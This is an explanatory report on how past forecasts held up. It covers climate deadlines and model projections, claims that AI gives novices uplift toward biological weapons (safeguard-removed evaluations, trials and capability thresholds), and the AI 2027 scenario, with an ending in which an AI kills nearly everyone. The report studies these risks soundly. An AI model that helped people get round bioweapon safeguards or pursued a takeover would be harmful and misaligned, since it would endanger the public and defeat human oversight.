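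Defenders of the deadline reply that it gets people to act. Asayama and colleagues concede that a temperature or a tonnage of carbon conveys little urgency to most people, and that the youth climate movement suggests a deadline may convey more. But Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC published its report, so the 12-year message cannot have started the movement, though it may have helped it grow. ThinkProgress, a liberal news site, defended O'Rourke on the narrower ground that he had spoken of the time available for action and had not said the world would end. Natalie Mahowald, one of the scientists the Associated Press consulted, did call 12 years a "robust number for trying to cut emissions".

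Allen rejects even that version, writing that halving emissions by 2030 means starting immediately and would not guarantee success. He adds that missing the target would not make further cuts pointless, because every half a degree matters. He supported the school strikes but worried about what the strikers would think in 2030, when another quarter of a degree of warming was "not going to feel like Armageddon" to most of them.

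In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy set an earlier deadline, warning in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) pointed out that this deadline had passed. Opponents had noticed the pattern by October 2018, when National Review complained that campaigners predict catastrophe and that when the prediction fails, "they change the deadline and try again" (quoted in The Weekly Sift's *The Media is Failing Us on Climate Change*, 2018). But the 2017 warning was at least half right, since researchers who drew up new emissions scenarios in 2026 concluded that the world can no longer keep to 1.5 °C without significant overshoot.

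Unlike in the glacier case, the IPCC had no false sentence to withdraw. Several IPCC authors corrected the misreading in public, but Asayama and colleagues criticise the panel as an institution for staying silent, which made it seem to endorse the deadline. They want it to challenge such claims openly, even if activists accuse it of becoming political. The panel's actual forecast range could still prove too late, if the long-term average temperature crosses 1.5 °C before 2030. *The hard road back from overshoot*, a 2026 feature in Nature Climate Change, describes global temperatures as already moving beyond that level.

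### How 17 temperature projections turned out

For *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched the literature for every early projection that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels they were based on. Critics of climate models, by contrast, often compare measured temperatures with one old graph. The researchers found 14 projections in papers from 1970 to 1993 and added one from each of the first three IPCC assessments. They left the 2007 assessment out of the main analysis because ten years of observations were too few to judge it by.

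A projection can miss because the model is wrong about the climate or because the modellers fed it the wrong future emissions. The study therefore includes two tests. The simple one compares projected and measured warming from the date of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. The other compares the amount of warming for each unit of forcing. Forcing is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. The authors calculated

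implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing),

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They did not rerun the old models with the correct emissions, but the ratio serves much the same purpose. They counted a projection as a match if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from observations included zero.

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections matched observations. Four of the others overestimated warming and three underestimated it. After allowing for differences between projected and actual forcing, 14 matched. There was no sign that the models as a group had systematically exaggerated or underestimated warming.

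The count rose from 10 to 14 because five projections that had missed on temperature matched on the second test, while one that had matched on temperature missed. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection gave roughly the right temperatures because two errors cancelled out. His model warmed too much for a given forcing, probably because it ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, but he had left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. Checking only the temperatures would have made his model look more reliable than it was.

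The second test is also probably easier to pass, because nobody knows the actual forcing precisely and the extra uncertainty widens the range that counts as a match. The study's skill scores support this, since the average was 0.69 on both tests even though more projections matched on the second. A projection scores 1 for perfect agreement and less than 0 if it does worse than assuming no change. Still, 0.69 is a good result for models from a time when many people thought the world was cooling.

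Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, directs the NASA institute where James Hansen developed one of the models it evaluates, so outsiders have reason to check the result. They can do so using the published data and code. The study covers only global average temperature, and a good record there does not indicate how accurate an assessment is about glaciers or rivers.

### Hansen's 1988 scenarios

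The projections Hansen presented to the US Senate in June 1988 are among the best known in climate science. He ran one model with three sets of assumptions. Scenario A assumed emissions so high that they "must eventually be on the high side of reality", Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and Scenario B lay between them and was "perhaps the most plausible". The table compares each scenario with what happened up to 2017.

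| Scenario | Assumed forcing | Projected warming | Skill on temperature | Skill after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grew 97% faster than observed | Too high | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | Grew 27% faster than observed | About 54% too high | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly constant after 2000 | Too low | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B shows how the allowance works. Its warming was 1.54 times the observed figure and its forcing grew 1.27 times as fast, so its warming per unit of forcing was roughly

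1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21 times the observed value.

With the correct forcing, the 54% excess would have been about 21%. A small part of the remainder arises because the models give air temperatures everywhere, while the measured records use water temperatures over the sea. The rest falls within the uncertainty, so Hausfather and colleagues judge Scenario B's physics consistent with observations. Most of the forcing error came from methane and from halocarbons, which include the refrigerants known as CFCs. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict CFCs and later phased them out, so part of the condition failed because of a successful policy.

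Scenario C shows the limits of this defence. It comes from the same model but fails both tests. Forcing levels off in this scenario, but the oceans keep warming for decades afterwards, so the warming per unit of forcing comes out too high. The ratio is a fair test only when the assumed and actual forcing follow reasonably similar paths.

Patrick Michaels, who had called for the IPCC chair's resignation over the glaciers, co-wrote a Wall Street Journal article for the thirtieth anniversary of Hansen's testimony, criticising the projections for overestimating warming. He had a point about temperature. A government that had planned for Scenario B would have prepared for 50% more warming than occurred, and the sound physics would have been little help to it. Hausfather and colleagues reply that nobody should expect climate modellers to foresee economic growth or technological change. That is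 a reasonable defence of the model, but a weaker one of the forecast.

Hansen's critics and defenders could settle how much of the error came from his model's physics only because he had published his assumed gas concentrations as numbers. An AI forecast that depends on "current trends" continuing can't be checked this way unless its authors state which trend they mean and how fast it is moving.

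### An Arctic date and a retired scenario

Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice researcher at the University of Cambridge, made a much riskier forecast in September 2012. With Arctic ice at a record low, he told the Guardian that it would probably disappear in summer by 2015 or 2016. About four million square kilometres remained in September 2016, and researchers usually call the Arctic ice-free only below one million. In 2013 the IPCC judged a nearly ice-free September likely before mid-century under the highest emissions scenario it assessed. Allen and colleagues later avoided calendar dates and projected one ice-free summer a century at 1.5 °C of warming and at least one a decade at 2 °C. Critics have cited Wadhams's missed date as a failure of climate science in general, but the IPCC had not endorsed his forecast and so had no need to correct it.

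The high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, caused the panel more trouble. It was published in 2011 as roughly the 90th percentile of futures without climate policy, after a decade in which global emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by nearly half. The IPCC's 2013 report gave 4.3 °C as its best estimate of warming under RCP8.5 by the end of the century. Emissions growth then slowed, and in April 2026 a group of researchers replaced the old scenarios with seven new ones, explaining that emissions as high as RCP8.5's had become implausible. The following month, President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

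McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck* that nearly everything in the post was mistaken. The IPCC had not created the scenario, retired it or admitted anything. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the revision, told the Associated Press (2026) that RCP8.5 had been a "low-probability high-risk scenario". He compared its use to flood planning in the Netherlands, where the government needs to consider more than the best guess. The revision also removed the most optimistic scenarios. Warming in the lowest new scenario peaks at about 1.7 °C, and van Vuuren estimates that the world is on course for 2.5 to 3 °C.

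Scientists are partly to blame for the confusion. The IPCC had warned against reading such scenarios as predictions, but some researchers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which made an extreme case sound like the expected one. In May 2026 the panel responded that it "does not own the scenarios". That is accurate, but the top of the temperature range in two successive IPCC assessments came from RCP8.5 and its successor, and few readers would have known that someone else had produced those scenarios.

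## Claims that AI helps novices make biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. That period ended in July 2026, so his forecast is one of the few claims about AI and biological weapons old enough to check. But nobody can say for certain whether it came true, partly because of how he worded it and partly because the evidence is hard to collect.

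### What Amodei told the Senate

Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to find out whether AI could supply knowledge that people can't get from Google or textbooks but need for the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) reported that the AI systems of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" if there were no "appropriate guardrails and mitigations".

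Amodei's forecast was about what AI systems would be able to do. He did not predict an attack or say that untrained people would succeed in making a weapon, so three years without either would not prove him wrong.

The forecast is hard to score for other reasons. Amodei gave no number for "substantial risk", and if he meant something like 30%, the most likely outcome was that AI would still fall short. The companies also added guardrails, so his condition was at least partly unmet. Researchers can test models with the safeguards switched off, but they would still need to know what counts as "all the missing pieces". Amodei described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. This was a sensible way to handle dangerous information, but it gave outsiders no list of steps to check.

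The evidence from the two-to-three-year window is mixed. By June 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest model as able to help people make known weapons. But in a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the work than novices without it. The forecast looks roughly right about the knowledge AI can supply, but premature about what untrained people can do with it.

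Some of the qualifications disappeared on the day of the hearing. In the spoken version quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, Amodei moved from "all the missing pieces" to "enabling many more actors" to carry out attacks without mentioning guardrails. The Washington Times (2023) reported a warning that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", which presented the risk he described as a certainty. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) more carefully reported that AI "could help" unskilled attackers. Assessors who rely on press reports of such a claim could easily publish a stronger prediction than anyone made.

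### From the first studies to the safeguards of 2025

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI help than with other available resources, which in most studies means the internet. In early 2024, two groups each measured it by having people write plans or answers.

At RAND, an American policy research institute, Christopher Mouton and colleagues asked small teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had the internet and one of two AI models, while others had only the internet. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than those without AI, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. The teams used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the result partly reflects how well the companies' safeguards worked.

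OpenAI avoided that problem by giving participants a research version of its GPT-4 model with weaker safeguards. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the model seemed to help the more knowledgeable group more.

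Bengio and colleagues caution that these early studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants and quickly went out of date. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a 2024 paper that cited OpenAI's exercise and a safety report on Anthropic's Claude 3 as reassurance. By April 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching its "high" risk level. The next month Anthropic reported that people who used its new model, Claude Opus 4, performed 2.53 times as well as those without it on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons.

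That effect is much larger than any found in 2024. But it too came from written work, and sample sizes in this field were tiny. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier uplift studies with only 8 to 10 participants.

Bengio and colleagues describe how three leading developers added safeguards and gave cautious reasons for doing so. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its policy. Anthropic had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as having "High capability" in biology and called this a "precautionary approach". Google DeepMind added protections after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model triggered an early warning under the company's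 own rules.

The companies had good reason to be cautious, because AI was improving quickly on tests of biological knowledge. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers what to do when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better on it than 94% of expert virologists, including on questions in their own specialities.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested whether novices could use this knowledge. They gave people difficult questions and computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. On each task, some participants could use several leading AI models and the others only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests had scores from experts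 working without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three.

The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were sometimes making the answers worse. The safeguards did not stop the novices from getting help, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining potentially dangerous information.

These results are striking, but only 57 people took part. Ten, none with a scientific background, took written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 typically did one programming task each, with or without AI. Some had experience of evaluating AI models or writing prompts for them, which few novices have. Everyone also knew whether they were using AI, which might have affected how hard they tried. Even so, an average effect of about fourfold, with a lower limit well above twofold, is strong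 evidence that AI helps novices answer questions about biology, though it is little evidence of whether they could then do the work by hand.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI improves novices' performance in biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without AI. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

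Over eight weeks the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together served as a harmless model of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone and without instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure of success.

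Four people in the AI group succeeded and five in the internet group:

4 ÷ 77 = 5.2% and 5 ÷ 76 = 6.6%.

The success rates, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, don't show that AI made people worse at the task. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters and also with AI more than doubling them.

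Even if AI doubled a novice's chance of finishing, from 5% to 10%, the AI group in a trial of this size would have no more successes than the other group about one time in seven. Researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that doubling. No one has run a laboratory trial of uplift anywhere near that large, and earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer.

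The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 40% of the AI group, or 31 people, would finish. Only four did, so the researchers can be confident that mid-2025 AI models did not help novices nearly that much.

The other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate for 21 of them.

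Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The 1.42 figure is probably the best single estimate available, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that performance on the easier tasks is evidence about performance on the harder ones. An assessment that quoted "1.4 times" without the interval would greatly overstate the finding.

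The trial may have overstated the danger in some ways and understated it in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also did the tasks separately and never had to carry out the whole process. But they had only eight weeks, and many made poor use of the AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models are also now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

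By early October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Anthropic did report a newer written trial that year in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's tests published alongside it. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable. This result supports the claim that AI makes experts more capable, which is different from the claim that it helps novices.

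### Forecasts that missed in both directions

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting competitions. It asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

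Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. These experts' predictions were therefore at least five years too late for a capability they considered a sign of much greater danger.

It would be a mistake to read the conditional forecast as implying that the risk is now about 1.5% a year. The participants were imagining a world in which AI had progressed much faster than they expected, and they might have revised their view of the test once they saw how easily AI passed it. A later survey suggests that forecasters did not accept the higher figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Although AI had already matched the virologists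 by then, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is only rough because these were different people.

The second survey also asked participants to predict the results of Active Site's trial. They overestimated the novices and overestimated the AI even more.

| Group | Expected to finish with internet only | Expected to finish with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
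| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The figures for each group are medians. The virologists did worst even though they knew the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. Each group was small, though, so the order could be partly due to chance.

Specialists thus expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but expected it to help novices in a laboratory far more than it did. Neither survey supports a general rule that experts exaggerate or underestimate the risks of AI. The direction of the error depends on whether the question is about how well a model answers questions or what a person can do with its help.

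Parry and colleagues told forecasters the result and surveyed them again. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters may already have had several reasons to think an outbreak unlikely that were unrelated to laboratory skill, such as how few people want to cause one. They also expected that if the trial were repeated with the same design, 7% of the AI group would finish with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. If somebody runs those trials, these will be among the few forecasts in the field with clear resolution criteria.

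### What Anthropic's thresholds mean

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds the company now uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could do the job of the rare experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Claims about novices therefore mainly concern CB-1, and a model can pass CB-1 while remaining well short of CB-2.

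In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that it was treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The public version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards. In July, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2.

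Assessors should notice a small change in Anthropic's wording between June and September. In June the company said that it would "treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities, which is a decision about precautions. In September it wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", which is a claim about the model that a good trial could contradict. The company may have meant nothing by the change. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the June release by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic had found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. If Anthropic was still that unsure in September, "judge that the model has" was too strong.

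The definitions can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover helping moderately resourced teams that already had expert support. Anthropic rewrote it in 2026 so that a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to reach, and a model that can significantly help well-resourced groups might have met the older description. An assessment that reports "no model has crossed CB-2" should therefore give the definition and its date.

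Outsiders have questioned the evidence for the reassuring findings. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the September decision on CB-2 depended mostly on the judgment of experts, possibly fewer than ten, that the model's advice was inadequate. Only three assessed chemical weapons. With so few, a different choice of experts could have led to a different decision.

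### Three ways to word the claim

The two international reports are cautious about biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues write in a heading that "evidence of real-world uplift is mixed", and add that it is hard to tell how much material barriers still hinder attackers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns more generally that advanced AI "may allow novice private actors to use AI in malicious ways", and lists biotechnology as one of several areas, along with fraud and cybersecurity. That warning is nearly impossible to prove wrong because it has no date or probability, but for the same reason a health ministry can do very little planning with it.

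Bengio and colleagues make a riskier claim when they say that recent studies suggest AI "can provide substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", though they add that larger studies are needed. Their report came out in February 2026, the same month as the results of Active Site's trial, which was larger and found no significant difference. A critic could use the trial to make the report look mistaken within weeks of publication. That would be unfair, because "assistance" can mean good advice as well as finished laboratory work, and Zhang and colleagues published strong evidence of good advice that same month. The critic would have had a better case if Bengio and colleagues had not said that larger studies were needed.

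A hastily written assessment might reduce this evidence to "AI enables novices to make biological weapons", "trials show no uplift" or "developers could not rule it out".

"AI enables novices" is the weakest of them. "Enables" suggests that AI is enough for a novice to succeed, but 73 of the 77 novices who had AI in the laboratory trial did not finish even the harmless version, although they were given all the materials. If a larger trial with current models again found little or no effect, it would badly damage the credibility of an assessment that had made this claim. Critics could quote the claim much as they quoted the 2035 glacier date, because it would have been published without adequate evidence.

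The opposite claim, "trials show no uplift", is already false for work on a computer, where Zhang and colleagues found a large effect. Even for laboratory work, it confuses failing to find an effect with finding that there is none. A repeat trial with newer models would contradict it if, say, 25% of the AI group finished and 5% of the internet group did. The worst case for the assessors would be an attack in which investigators found that an untrained person had relied on AI. The public would remember that the assessors had told governments in an official report not to worry, and it would hardly help the assessors to explain that they had been describing trials of older models.

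"Developers could not rule it out" is a precautionary statement, so it is hard to contradict. But the less informative a test is, the less it can rule out, and a company that tests ten people can hardly ever exclude a moderate effect. Assessors who repeat the phrase would be embarrassed if it turned out that the tests could not have ruled out uplift from any model, however weak, or that a developer had much stronger evidence of danger than it had disclosed. The phrase could also start to sound like a formula if companies used it every year and no one saw any harm. It is already out of date for Anthropic's newest models, which the company now says do have the capability.

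### Thin evidence and the cost of waiting

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, reviewed the research and concluded that much of it was speculative or methodologically immature, and that the available studies did not suggest an immediate risk. Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, three of Peppin's co-authors, were also in the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues cite other experts who argue that novices would still have significant difficulty obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures.

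Much of this criticism still holds. The evidence consists of a few written studies, one laboratory trial with nine successes, and companies' judgments about their own products. Companies benefit from appearing responsible, and perhaps from making their models sound powerful, but they also benefit from being able to sell them, so it is hard to say which way their judgments are likely to be biased. Researchers use harmless substitutes because laws and treaties prevent them from testing real biological weapons. Some of the most relevant results are also secret.

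The usual reply is that proof may come too late. Both international reports describe this as an evidence dilemma, in which governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. In 2023 Amodei gave a similar reason for basing policy on where the technology would be in two or three years. The argument is stronger for biological weapons than for most AI risks, because a single failure could kill a great many people.

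*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, puts numbers on it. It gives an estimate of what would happen if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also made a significant difference to attack planning. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. If that figure refers to the increase, the average epidemic would kill about

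10,000 ÷ 0.005 = 2 million people.

These numbers are very uncertain, as the study acknowledges, and the result depends heavily on the assumed death toll. But they show why a government might reasonably pay for safeguards against an event that is unlikely in any given year.

The size of the possible harm is a good argument for precautions, but it isn't evidence that AI enables novices. Assessors who want governments to act can use that argument, and they gain little by overstating the evidence of uplift. They should also mention the drawbacks of precautions, since many of the same AI capabilities are useful for developing vaccines and medicines. Critics and people who favour early action could agree on all the trial results and still disagree about how much of that benefit is worth giving up.

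### Why years without an attack would settle little

A period without an attack is very weak evidence against the estimates that experts have given. Critics will probably still say that the warnings were wrong, and that criticism will be fair if somebody predicted an attack by a date that has passed.

Take the two figures from the 2025 survey, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, and suppose the risk stays constant. The chance of ten years without a large human-caused epidemic is

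0.997¹⁰ ≈ 97% at the lower risk, and 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 86% at the higher one.

Under both estimates, ten years without an epidemic is the likely outcome. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore be only about 53% confident in the lower one after ten such years. It would take around 190 years without an epidemic to make the lower estimate ten times as likely as the higher one.

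An epidemic would be more informative, and one in the first year would favour the higher estimate by five to one. But the surveys asked about all epidemics that people cause, and in the later survey Parry and colleagues explicitly counted laboratory accidents, so the epidemic might have nothing to do with AI. Even after a deliberate attack, investigators would have to find out whether the attackers had used AI and whether they would have failed without it. A quiet period is also ambiguous, because it could mean that AI gives little help, that the safeguards are working or that hardly anyone has tried.

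Repeating Active Site's experiment with current models and several hundred people in each group would take about eight weeks in the laboratory. Assessors would learn more from the result about whether AI helps novices than from a decade without an attack.

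## AI 2027 and the revision of published timelines

People who forecast the pace of AI get new evidence every few weeks, whereas years without a biological attack provide little. Some forecasters publish new dates several times a year. The best-documented example is *AI 2027*, a scenario from a small American nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. After publishing it in April 2025, the group moved its dates later, then moved them earlier again during 2026.

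### What the authors published and what they believed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He and his colleagues point out that an earlier scenario of his correctly anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. His co-author Eli Lifland has one of the best records in competitive forecasting. The other authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable.

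| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell the first AI agents as personal assistants, but they are unreliable |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research |
| March 2027 | AI can do all of OpenBrain's coding |
| By September 2027 | AI does research better than the best human researchers |
| Around the end of 2027 | Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work |

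The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in charge.

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later.

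The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years and "never". Her most likely year is 2027. Her median is 2029, because

5 + 20 + 15 + 12 = 52%.

She also thinks there is an 80% chance that 2027 will not be the year. A title that names the most likely year can be an honest summary of such a forecast and still be likely to turn out wrong.

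FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast published with AI 2027, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters expected.

### Why readers took it for a prediction

*AI 2027* is only partly a scenario in the strict sense. Its first sentence begins "We predict", though that prediction is about the effect of AI over a decade. It also gives predictive accuracy as its goal, and its authors later said they had worked hard to fill the text with "concrete, falsifiable predictions". Readers therefore had reason to take it as a forecast.

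Lifland defended the format in the AXRP interview. He argued that vague stories are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific one in detail is useful even if it is unlikely. This is a good reason to write scenarios. However, people who have only heard of AI 2027 know just its title, which consists of a subject and a year.

People repeated the year and dropped the uncertainty, as they had with the "12 years" left to save the climate. But AI 2027 put the year in its title, so its authors bear more of the responsibility than the IPCC did. The title probably also won them readers. Within weeks, US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview, and very few forecasts get that kind of attention.

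### Later dates, then earlier ones

The revisions are easy to misreport because they concern different events. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, since the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is a still higher bar. It is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which is roughly what most people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

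| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario has coding automated in March 2027; Kokotajlo's median for AGI is about 2028 |
| December 2025 | Median for an automated coder: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Median for an automated coder: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
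| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened over 2025. On 31 December it released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

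Three months later they reversed about a year and a half of the change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, most of them based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR had improved its tests, and new models were still advancing quickly on them. But one reason was a judgment. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability. He cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, and Kokotajlo thought each doubling took four months, so on steady growth this judgment alone would bring the date forward by

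1.6 × 4 ≈ 6 months,

or about a third of the total change.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved and that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. They had begun to extrapolate from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers. Less than three months later, they made a much larger revision.

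The main cause of the revision was a report METR published on 5 November. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, reached five months earlier than in the original scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

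Other specialists also underestimated the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

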